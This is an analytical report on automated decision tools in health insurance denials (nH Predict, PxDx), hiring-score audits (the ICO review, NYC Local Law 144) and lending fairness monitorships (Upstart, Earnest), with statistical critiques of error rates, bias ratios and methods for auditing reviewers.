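nH Predict is a tool from naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020. It estimates how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, how much therapy they will need and how well they will recover, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The patients and families suing the company say in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that it does this by comparing each patient with a database of six million others.

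An estimate of 17 days becomes a recommendation to reject further payment if staff treat day 17 as the day to stop paying, as the plaintiffs allege. They say UnitedHealth told employees to keep stays within 1 per cent of the prediction, and disciplined or dismissed those who didn't. On a 20-day stay, 1 per cent is about five hours, so such a target would make sense only as an average over many patients. It could still do harm, because an employee who allowed one patient a long stay would have to shorten others.

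UnitedHealth describes a different process, in which about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The company also says coordinators have not used the tool for prior authorization since May 2023.

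The company does acknowledge that coordinators consult the prediction when they choose a date to review a stay, which could affect denials, although it says they make the final choice using clinical judgement. Suppose two patients need the same care, but the tool predicts 14 days for one and 24 for the other. If coordinators schedule reviews two days before the predicted discharge, the first patient faces a possible denial ten days earlier. Both sides' accounts could therefore be partly right, because the medical director may judge the case honestly without ever seeing the prediction, even though the prediction determined when the case arrived.

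UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the nH Predict software in 2019, according to a Senate investigation cited in *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026). The increase is a good reason to suspect the software, but naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived at the same time, so we can't tell from the increase alone which of them caused it.

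In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a written promise to its members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court will not decide whether each patient needed more care, so either side could win whether or not the denials were medically wrong.

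In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool's design and the savings the company expected from buying naviHealth, but not the source code. UnitedHealth must also produce evaluation, pay and disciplinary records for its care coordinators and medical directors. These records may matter most, because they should show whether the 1 per cent target existed and what happened to staff who missed it.

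No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue as a class and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may have changed. On 1 September the judge let UnitedHealth amend its defence and told both sides to propose a new timetable (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026), and Georgetown Law lists another scheduling order on 18 September.

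### PxDx

The Cigna case concerns a simpler system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), which checks whether Cigna covers the billed test or treatment for the diagnosis on the bill. If not, the claim goes to a company doctor to sign the denial. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for ProPublica in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

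At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, compared with 10,000 hours at two minutes each. Nobody can open and read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the average makes sense only if doctors signed denials in batches.

Cigna replied that PxDx is a sorting tool that matches codes and does not use AI. It said that the process speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures, and that it denies nobody care because the review happens after treatment. This differs from the UnitedHealth case, where a denial can send a patient home, but Cigna's patients may still have to pay the bill.

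A fast denial can be correct. If a plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, comparing the test and diagnosis codes is enough to reject the claim, and a doctor's review adds little. The review matters when the patient has a second condition that justifies the test but is missing from the bill, because the reviewer can find that condition only by opening the patient's file.

KFF Health News, reporting on a congressional hearing, quoted Cigna's chief executive, David Cordani, as saying that AI is "never used for a denial". His statement is consistent with everything ProPublica described if PxDx is not AI. A law that restricts only AI could therefore miss a system like PxDx, although the patient has the same problem whether a language model or a table of codes picked out the claim.

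Patients are suing Cigna in a federal court in California. Under the court's *Minute Order* (2026), the plaintiffs had until 15 October to ask to sue as a class, and the last written argument on that request is due on 24 February 2027.

### Testing the "90% error rate"

The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case say that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". Within days of the original lawsuit in November 2023, Payerchin's *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* reported the figure as one of their main allegations.

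This number is based on a later paragraph of the complaint, not on a test of the software. That paragraph alleges that internal appeals and administrative law judges reverse more than 90 per cent of denials. The plaintiffs must mean more than 90 per cent of the denials that patients appealed, because they also say that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. They give no source for the figure and allege it "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things their clients believe but have not yet proved. UnitedHealth denies the allegation in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

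The 0.2 per cent figure comes from a study of insurance that people bought on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces in 2021, so it is not a figure for Medicare Advantage.

Even if both figures were right, they would tell us almost nothing about the error rate. Let *a* be the share of denials that patients appeal and *r* the share of those appeals that succeed. If every successful appeal exposes an error and every failed one confirms a correct denial, the share of denials that were wrong lies between:

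*ar* and 1 − *a*(1 − *r*)

By the plaintiffs' figures, patients appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180 of those appeals. Any number of the 99,800 denials that are not appealed could be wrong, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 per cent.

The official Medicare Advantage data narrow the range a little. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from a non-profit health research organisation, gives the latest figures:

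| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization decisions | 49.8 million | 52.8 million |
| Denied in full or in part | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Share of denials that patients or their doctors appealed | 11.7% | 11.5% |

Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the appealed denials in 2024. Of every 1,000 denials, 115 were appealed and about 93 were reversed. The next table shows how much the estimated share of wrong denials depends on the 885 that nobody appealed.

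| If this share of the unappealed denials was wrong | Share of all denials that were wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| 20% | 27% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 81%, as among appealed denials | 81% |
| All | 98% |

Even the lower figure may overstate insurers' mistakes, because a reversal doesn't always mean the insurer made one. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. In that case the denial may have followed the rules, but the patient still waited longer for care that the insurer eventually covered.

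One federal review avoided the problem by sampling denials whether or not anyone had appealed. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services examined prior authorization denials from a week in June 2019 and reported in 2022 that 13 per cent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is much nearer the bottom of the range than the top. But the sample covered many insurers and kinds of care, and UnitedHealth started using nH Predict for its own plans in July 2019, after the sampled week, so the error rate for denials involving that tool is still unknown.

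The share of denials that are wrong doesn't measure nH Predict's own error rate, because it leaves out predictions that didn't contribute to a denial. If the tool made 1,000 predictions and 100 contributed to denials, 90 of which were wrong, the other 900 predictions could still have been highly accurate.

### Who appeals

People who appeal are probably not typical of everyone who is denied, so the 81 per cent row in the table is probably not the best guess. Appealing takes effort, so people are more likely to do it when the denial looks plainly wrong and a doctor is willing to help. Frank Perry, one of the UnitedHealth plaintiffs, was married to a physician. According to the complaint, she phoned the company to dispute a denial of rehabilitation, and it eventually agreed to cover his stay. A patient with the same injury but nobody to make that call might have been just as entitled to the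 care.

That example also points to the opposite bias, because some patients with the strongest cases may be too ill or confused to appeal. Others pay for the care themselves or go without it. We can't tell from the appeal figures which bias is larger, though the inspector general's result suggests that denials patients don't appeal are wrong much less often than those they do.

The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth usually doesn't contest appeals that reach an administrative law judge, so that nobody can take the case further. If that is true, a patient's win before a judge is poor evidence that the denial was wrong, which weakens the plaintiffs' own 90 per cent figure.

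The patients' experiences also fit the 80.7 per cent figure badly. Of the first five patients in the complaint, only Glennette Kell and Darlene Buckner won a formal appeal, and Kell lost the next one. Five people are far too few to estimate a rate, and patients who lost their appeals have more reason to sue. But the five patients' cases went mainly to the outside organisations that review decisions to end a stay, while the 80.7 per cent covers insurers reconsidering their own prior authorization denials. Appeals to the outside organisations may succeed much less often.

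Winning an appeal doesn't always restore the care. Buckner had gone home after heart surgery when UnitedHealth refused to cover a nursing facility. She won her appeal within a day, but needed a new referral and was admitted four days later. She says her condition worsened in the meantime. Kell received a second denial letter the day before she won her first appeal, and says she ended up paying about $10,000. Both women's first appeals would count as successes in appeal statistics.

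Comparing insurers by denial rate alone can also be misleading. UnitedHealth had the highest denial rate in KFF's comparison, but it required authorization less often than most. Ranking insurers by denials per member gives a rather different order.

| Insurer, 2024 | Requests per member | Share denied | Denials per 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 1.0 | 12.8% | About 13 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | About 13 |
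| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | About 13 |
| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | About 36 |

UnitedHealth's members therefore faced about as many denials as Humana's or Elevance's. When an insurer stops requiring authorization for routine care, it mostly removes requests it would have approved, so its denial rate rises even if it denies no more requests than before. These totals cover all kinds of care, so they don't show whether UnitedHealth is unusually strict about nursing facilities.

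### Laws that reserve denials for clinicians

Under federal rules from 2023 and guidance from 2024, a Medicare Advantage insurer can't use software that ignores a patient's individual circumstances to decide whether care is medically necessary. A health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) reports that the rules for Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, require "an individual" with suitable expertise to make a managed care plan's denials but do not mention AI.

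Many states have added their own laws. Illinois allows only a "clinical peer" to deny care as medically unnecessary. Arizona requires a health care provider to review the case independently before the insurer denies it, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Georgia will require a licensed provider to review and approve denials starting in January 2027, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws*.

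These state laws protect fewer people than their wording suggests. Most Americans with employer insurance are in self-funded plans, where the employer pays the claims itself and federal law displaces most state insurance rules. Those plans must give their members a "full and fair" review, but the government hasn't explained what that means when software does the reviewing. The state laws also deal mainly with medical necessity, so an insurer that refuses a claim because the plan excludes the treatment may not need to involve a clinician.

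There is little direct evidence that such laws change outcomes. The Medicare Advantage rules took effect for coverage in 2024, and the denial rate rose that year from 6.4 to 7.7 per cent. Insurers still reversed more than four in five of the denials that patients appealed. If clinicians had begun to catch many more wrongful rejections before they were sent, we might expect both figures to fall. But the comparison is a weak test, because the rules partly clarified duties that insurers already had, and some insurers were changing which services needed authorization. Most of the state laws are too new to judge.

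Cigna's PxDx system is the clearest evidence that a clinician's signature can give patients almost no protection. KFF describes a separate case in which the US Labor Department accused a large claims administrator of denying claims in bulk without assessing each patient's medical need. The company settled, and a fund now compensates patients for improper denials. A law requiring a clinician to make each denial would have forbidden that practice, but would have stopped Cigna's only if regulators had checked what its doctors did before signing.

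A legal requirement that a doctor "independently review" a decision is stricter than a requirement to "approve" it, but even the stricter rule is hard to enforce without records of what the doctor opened and for how long. Some states have gone further, with rules that could produce such evidence. Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect an automated system at any time, and California requires insurers to assess their tools periodically and revise them to improve accuracy.

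Insurers could also record why they reversed each denial. If the second reviewer had the same documents as the first, the first reviewer probably made a mistake. If a missing test result changed the decision, a phone call to the doctor might have prevented the denial, but requiring approval from someone more senior would not have helped.

Medicare Advantage insurers have so far reported totals that combine every kind of care, but the government is testing more detailed reporting in 2026 and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027. Researchers could then compare insurers' denials of nursing facility stays and see whether denials fall when an insurer changes its software or gives its doctors more time.

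## What audits have found, and what they cannot see

Appeal figures leave out rejections that nobody contests, but an auditor can choose which cases to examine, as the US inspector general did with Medicare Advantage denials. The findings then depend on whether the auditor looks at the system's recommendations, the workflow in which reviewers act on them, or the company's compliance with a rule.

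| What the auditor examines | Data needed | Who controls access |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | The system's output for each applicant, and the applicant's sex, race or other group | The vendor for the model, and usually the deployer for the applicants |
| Workflow, including reviewers | The recommendation and final decision for each case, what the reviewer saw and how long they spent | The deployer |
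| Compliance with a rule | Whatever the rule requires, such as published results, notices and dates | Nobody for published documents, and the company for the rest, unless a regulator can demand them |

A company can do well in one of these audits and badly in another. For example, an employer could publish every document the law requires about a tool while its recruiters reject low-scoring applicants without reading their applications.

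### How UK employers use hiring scores

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, examines the hiring workflow. The regulator's staff searched for employers likely to be using automated hiring tools, partly by reading customer case studies on more than ten vendors' websites. They then checked the employers' privacy notices and careers pages for signs of automated decisions. According to the review's *Introduction*, they contacted 37 employers from a range of sectors, met 16 by video and corresponded with the other 21. Employers explained how they used the tools, and some demonstrated them. The ICO also received privacy notices, risk assessments and records of how employers handle personal data.

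Most of the employers said that their software only supported decisions made by hiring managers, but the ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 were probably making solely automated decisions about candidates. Employers generally told managers to look at the scores on a dashboard and select people by hand. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Managers weighed up the answers of successful candidates, but they gave many low scorers only a glance before confirming the rejection and didn't look at others at all.

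The number of applications helps explain this. In one of the ICO's examples, a company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. Reading each one for three minutes would take 500 hours, while reading only the 500 highest-scoring ones would take 25. Almost all of the time the software saves comes from not reading the other 9,500.

Auditors need to check the files of low-scoring candidates. They could easily miss the problem if they only read the training manual, which may tell managers to review everyone, or only watched managers choose whom to interview. The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) reports that the ICO had audited several vendors in 2024 and made almost 300 recommendations. Those audits showed that employers could use suitability scores to make decisions even when the vendor had not designed the tool for that, but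 the ICO had to ask employers to find out whether they were doing so.

The ICO picked companies it already suspected of automating decisions, so the figure of 16 out of 37 isn't an estimate for UK employers in general. Participation was voluntary, and the ICO describes the work as "not an audit or investigation". The documents it lists don't include logs of how long managers spent on each file, which would have shown directly how briefly they looked. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent said they automated rejections entirely. A company's own survey is weak evidence, but it suggests that the practice extends well beyond these 16 employers.

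The ICO's *Key findings* says the review covered employers' processes, not outcomes for candidates, so it can't show whether the candidates whose applications went unread were any good. Most of the employers couldn't have supplied information on outcomes anyway, since only a few regularly reviewed them for bias.

All 16 employers agreed to act on the ICO's recommendations, and the ICO's *Next steps* says it gave them a deadline. The review does not name the employers, so a rejected candidate can't find out whether their application was one of those nobody read.

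### What New York City's bias audits calculate

New York City's Local Law 144 focuses on automated tools' recommendations. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates the selection-rate ratio for each sex and racial group. If it scores them, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scored above the median. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

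Using the median as the cut-off can hide a large disparity. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1, which is accurate for that cut-off. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and these are 75 men and 25 women, women's chance of an interview is a third of men's.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no public collection, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. Only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had posted one, although more than 98 per cent use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so this gap doesn't show how many companies broke it.

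In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. That figure overstates the problem, because an auditor who combines two sexes with seven racial categories has 14 groups to compare, and a small group can have a low ratio by chance. Gerchick and colleagues also examined each set of comparisons separately, such as all the racial groups in one audit. Of the sets with a ratio below 0.8, 41 per cent included a non-white group whose rate was less than four-fifths of the white group's. The others had no clear pattern, and none of the low ratios came from comparing men and women alone.

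Missing information makes even the higher ratios uncertain. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left those people out. Suppose a tool selects 50 per cent of the most successful group and 90 of the 200 applicants known to be in group B, which gives group B a ratio of 0.9. If another 100 applicants did not state their group, the true ratio depends on which groups they belonged to and how many from each were selected.

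| If all 100 belonged to group B and | Group B's selection rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The tool selected none of them | 90 / 300 = 30% | 0.60 |
| The tool selected 45 of them | 135 / 300 = 45% | 0.90 |
| The tool selected all of them | 190 / 300 = 63% | 1.27 |

When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all applicants with missing data belonged to one group, 70 per cent of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is very unlikely to be true. When they instead assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent, which is the more useful estimate.

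Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law allows "test data" where there isn't enough historical data, and 16 per cent of the reports used it. One auditor had a computer generate the applicants' scores at random, so any ratio calculated from them contained no information about how the tool treats people.

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, but the law lets auditors combine data from several employers. An employer can therefore publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues think JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably all published results from the same analyses of HireVue's tools. This could be lawful, but two employers can use the same tool with different cut-offs, so a candidate can't tell from a pooled ratio how either one treats its applicants.

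### Why these audits miss the reviewers

Even complete data on one employer's recommendations would not show what its recruiters did with them. Reviewers can widen or narrow a gap while the tool's own ratio stays the same, as in the earlier example of overturned rejections. A published audit can therefore make an employer look better or worse than it is.

Whether Local Law 144 applies depends on how much recruiters rely on a tool's output. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer therefore has to assess its recruiters' reliance on the score before it knows whether it needs an audit. The audit doesn't measure that reliance, so nobody outside the company can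 check the employer's assessment, and an employer that says the score is one factor among many can publish nothing.

### How the city checked compliance

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. State auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. They also phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department.

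Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one test caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. They wrote for DCI Consulting, which conducts bias audits and so may benefit from stricter enforcement. They report that the department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about.

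The department said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but its check was unlikely to find any. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so the check could not catch an employer that should have published one and didn't. Candidates can't identify these employers either, because without a notice they have no way of knowing that a tool scored them. The 17 potential problems also remain unconfirmed, since the department did not commit to investigating them fully.

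Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but they are unlikely to worry many employers because they depend on complaints from people who don't know they have grounds to complain. By contrast, a Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 will require employers to give notices but not to commission bias audits, as Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains. Courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they hear a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to run tests whose results they would want a judge to see, but applicants will have no published figures to compare.

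### Upstart: an audit by agreement

Auditors of lending have sometimes had much better access. Upstart runs an online lending platform whose model uses applicants' education as well as their credit records. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that people who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more for loans than similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed the report.

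In December 2020 Upstart nevertheless signed an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation. Under the agreement (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020), the law firm Relman Colfax became the independent monitor and could choose the tests after reviewing Upstart's data. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (Relman Colfax, 2024) is the last of the firm's four public reports on the monitorship.

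Relman Colfax and its statisticians first checked whether any of the model's variables worked mainly as a stand-in for race, national origin, sex or age. They found no good evidence of this. Some variables could predict whether a borrower was 62 or older, but they also seemed to help predict repayment for reasons other than age. They tested variables one at a time, so they could not rule out a stand-in the model had created by combining several.

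The monitor then compared approval rates and found a gap for Black applicants that was statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice. It recommended treating a gap as large enough to matter when the ratio of approval rates is below 0.90, a stricter standard than the four-fifths rule. Black, Hispanic and female applicants also received somewhat higher interest rates, but these differences were below the monitor's thresholds. The monitor did not test the results for Native American or multiracial applicants because its estimates for those groups were too unreliable.

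Finally, the monitor looked for a different version of the model that would narrow the approval gap and still predict well. It found one that it thought would probably have been viable. By then Upstart had updated its model, so the monitor recommended that the company repeat the search with each new version instead of adopting that alternative.

Upstart accepted nearly all of the recommendations but would not agree with the monitor on how much accuracy it should give up. In an invented example, the existing model scores 80.0 on a measure of accuracy, with an uncertainty range of 79.5 to 80.5, and a fairer model scores 79.7. The monitor would accept the fairer model because its score is within the range. Upstart would compare the two models directly and reject the fairer one if it were worse by 0.3, give or take 0.1.

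Upstart's comparison is the better test of whether the fairer model is less accurate. When both models make predictions about the same loans, an unlucky sample lowers both scores, so the difference between them is more certain than either score alone. But the comparison doesn't show whether a loss of 0.3 matters. Relman Colfax points out that some lenders limit how far a model's performance may drop before they rebuild it. A lender that accepts a 5 per cent drop in performance during routine checks would struggle to explain why a much smaller drop rules out a fairer model.

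The monitor also found that a fairer model could predict defaults almost exactly as well as the existing one, so it lost accuracy mainly in predicting early repayment. Upstart replied that the investors who fund its loans are very sensitive to the accuracy of both predictions. The dispute matters for other lenders because companies build their models to score as highly as possible on their chosen measure, so an alternative will usually score slightly lower. A lender that rejects any loss of accuracy may therefore never adopt a fairer model, however often it searches for one.

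By the end, Upstart was testing for disparities before every update and searching for alternatives whenever a ratio fell below 0.90. It planned to use its newest search technique only when a ratio fell below 0.80, citing the operational cost. Before the testing began, it had also switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by their graduates' average income. It included an adjustment so that colleges where at least 80 per cent of students belong to one racial group were not at a disadvantage on average.

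None of this was a finding that Upstart had broken the law, and Relman Colfax says it often finds such gaps in other lenders' models. In a statement reported by National Mortgage News, Upstart attributed approval disparities for Black applicants to causes outside its model, calling them "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities".

### Earnest: an investigation that included the underwriters

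In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general. National Law Review reports that the investigation covered both automated and manual underwriting, including how staff overrode the models.

Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which people who attended a particular college default on their loans. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised in approvals and loan terms. The announcement does not give the approval rates. A separate rule automatically rejected applicants because of their immigration status. These were people without at least a green card, according to ABA Banking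 Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025).

The attorney general also alleged that underwriters often bypassed the models without clear standards or documentation, and that they tended to favour applicants whose career or education suggested a high future income. Earnest's policy required senior staff to oversee exceptions. The office alleged that the company had trained its models on arbitrary human decisions, so one underwriter's hunch about a promising career could have influenced how the software treated later applicants.

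A model may learn a bias from the underwriters whose past decisions it was trained on, which makes it harder to say where the bias came from. An auditor who tested only the model might find a disparity and recommend changing its variables, but the disparity could return if the company retrained the model on the same underwriters' decisions. To find the cause, an auditor needs to know which past decisions the model learned from and who made them.

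Earnest agreed to stop using the Cohort Default Rate and the immigration rule, to adopt written policies and tests for its models, and to report regularly to the attorney general. It denied the allegations and denied breaking any law. The table compares the two cases.

| | Upstart | Earnest |
|---|---|---|
| How outsiders got access | By agreement with two advocacy groups | Through a state investigation |
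| What they examined | The lending model | The models and the underwriters |
| Approval gap | Found for Black applicants | Alleged for Black and Hispanic applicants |
| Company's response | Did not deny the gap, but disputed part of the remedy | Denied the allegations |
| Main changes | More testing and searches for fairer models | A payment, two rules dropped, and new controls |

The Upstart case provides better evidence about a model, because the monitor had the data and published its methods. The Earnest case ended in a settlement, so the public has only the allegations and the denial, but it is a better guide to what an audit should cover.

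### How to audit the reviewers

A deployer can start to learn how its own reviewers behave by counting their overrides, without an investigation, if it counts them separately for each group and in each direction. Suppose a lender's system assesses 1,000 men and 1,000 women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| System recommends approval | 600 | 500 |
| Reviewers change to rejection | 12 | 25 |
| System recommends rejection | 400 | 500 |
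| Reviewers change to approval | 40 | 25 |
| All overrides | 52 (5.2%) | 50 (5.0%) |
| Finally approved | 628 | 500 |

Overrides added a net 28 approvals for men and none for women, which lowered the selection-rate ratio from 0.83 to 0.80. Men whom the system marked "reject" were twice as likely as women to be approved anyway. A manager who looked only at overall override rates would miss this, because they are almost identical for men and women.

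This doesn't prove that the reviewers were biased, because the rejected men may have had stronger applications. Comparing men and women with similar scores would help, but the score may not reflect what the reviewers noticed. The obvious next step is to read the written reasons for the 40 and 25 approvals.

Review times also need to be reported separately for green and red files, because a reasonable overall average can hide very short reviews of red ones. A recruiter with 100 files could average one minute per file by spending four minutes on each of 20 green candidates and 15 seconds on each of 80 red ones. The ICO described this pattern. An employer that reported the two averages separately would notice it in the first month.

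A deployer can test whether reviewers catch mistakes by planting files with known answers, like the fictional threats used in X-ray screening. It should attach a wrong recommendation to some files and a right one to others, to measure how many errors reviewers correct and how often they overturn a good recommendation. It can also run the name test that researchers use on language models, by sending the same file to different reviewers under a man's name and a woman's name.

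A small number of planted cases gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch wrong recommendations. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the best estimate of their catch rate is 60 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. If a team catches 120 of 200, the range narrows to between 53 and 67 per cent. The deployer can therefore judge a team's performance fairly well in a few months, but should not discipline one person on the basis of 20 files.

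Planted cases also have to resemble real ones, both in appearance and in how often the recommendation is wrong. If one recommendation in ten is wrong in the test but only one in a hundred is wrong in ordinary work, reviewers may become more suspicious than usual, and the test will then overstate how well they catch errors. Someone also has to remove the planted files before the system sends letters or money to fictitious people.

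The most informative method is to hide the recommendation on a random sample of real cases, as suggested earlier for measuring the influence of a red score. A deployer can then compare the gap between groups in this sample with the gap in the ordinary workflow to learn whether the recommendation widens or narrows it.

| | Men approved | Women approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers see the recommendation | 62% | 50% | 12 points |
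| Reviewers don't see it | 60% | 55% | 5 points |

Here the recommendation seems to add seven points to the gap. But with 400 files in each of the four categories, the margin of error on that figure is about ten points either way, so the increase could be due to chance. With 1,600 files in each category, or 6,400 in total, the margin falls to about five points. A large bank could collect that many files quickly, but a small employer might need its vendor to pool results from several customers.

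Lenders can also use the sample to see whether people the system would have rejected repay their loans, because reviewers who can't see the recommendation will approve some of them. Those approved will probably be better risks than the average rejected applicant, since a reviewer chose them, so this doesn't replace a sample approved at random. But it costs less than random approval and provides some of the outcomes that an ordinary audit lacks.

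The sample can't show which decisions were right at the time, so it works best alongside the planted cases, whose answers are known.

### Ranking individual decisions for review

Most of these methods produce averages, so an employer that discovers a disparity still has to find the applicants it affected. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Jay Barach, August 2026) proposes a way to find them. The method changes characteristics such as sex and race in each applicant's record to those of the more successful group, then scores the record again. It flags a rejection if the applicant would have passed with the changed characteristics. Auditors can also rank all the decisions by how much the score changed and review those with the largest changes first.

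The test used real data, but not hiring records. One dataset came from the US census, with an income above $50,000 standing in for passing the screening, and the other was the COMPAS criminal justice data. Vendors' own systems were not available, so Barach trained the scoring models for the test and gave them people's protected characteristics directly.

On the census data, the scoring model wrongly held back 0.9 per cent of people because of those characteristics. Reviewing the 5 per cent of decisions where the score had moved most would uncover 55 per cent of these cases. In a test set of 14,653 people, an auditor would read about 730 files to find about 73 of the 132 people affected. Choosing files because the person belonged to a disadvantaged group would uncover only 6 per cent of the cases.

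This result is less impressive than it looks, because the ranking adds little to what the auditor already knows. The study defines a biased decision as one that changes when the characteristics change, and scoring every record twice shows which decisions those are. The auditor could find all 132 rejections that became approvals by reading only those files, which are less than 1 per cent of the total.

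The census results are also hard to explain. Giving everyone the characteristics of the more successful group should mostly raise scores, so most of the changed decisions should be rejections that became approvals. In the COMPAS data, 2.7 per cent of decisions changed, and nearly all of them (2.65 percentage points) went from rejection to approval. In the census data, 8.0 per cent changed, but only 0.9 points went from rejection to approval. The other 7.1 points must be approvals that became rejections, which amounts to more than half of the model's approvals. The test may have used a different baseline from the one the paper describes, in which case the number of people held back could also be wrong.

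A real hiring tool would be harder to audit this way because it usually isn't given an applicant's sex or race. The auditor would have to decide which details to change, such as the name of a women's college or a gap in employment, and would miss any they hadn't thought of. The missed details could have a large effect. In the census test, after Barach corrected every flagged decision, the ratio for women rose from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below 0.8, because permitted details such as education and working hours also differed between the groups.

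The auditor would also need the vendor's permission to run altered records through its model. If the tool is a language model, it may give the same CV different scores on different runs, so the auditor would have to run each version several times before treating a small difference in score as a sign of bias.
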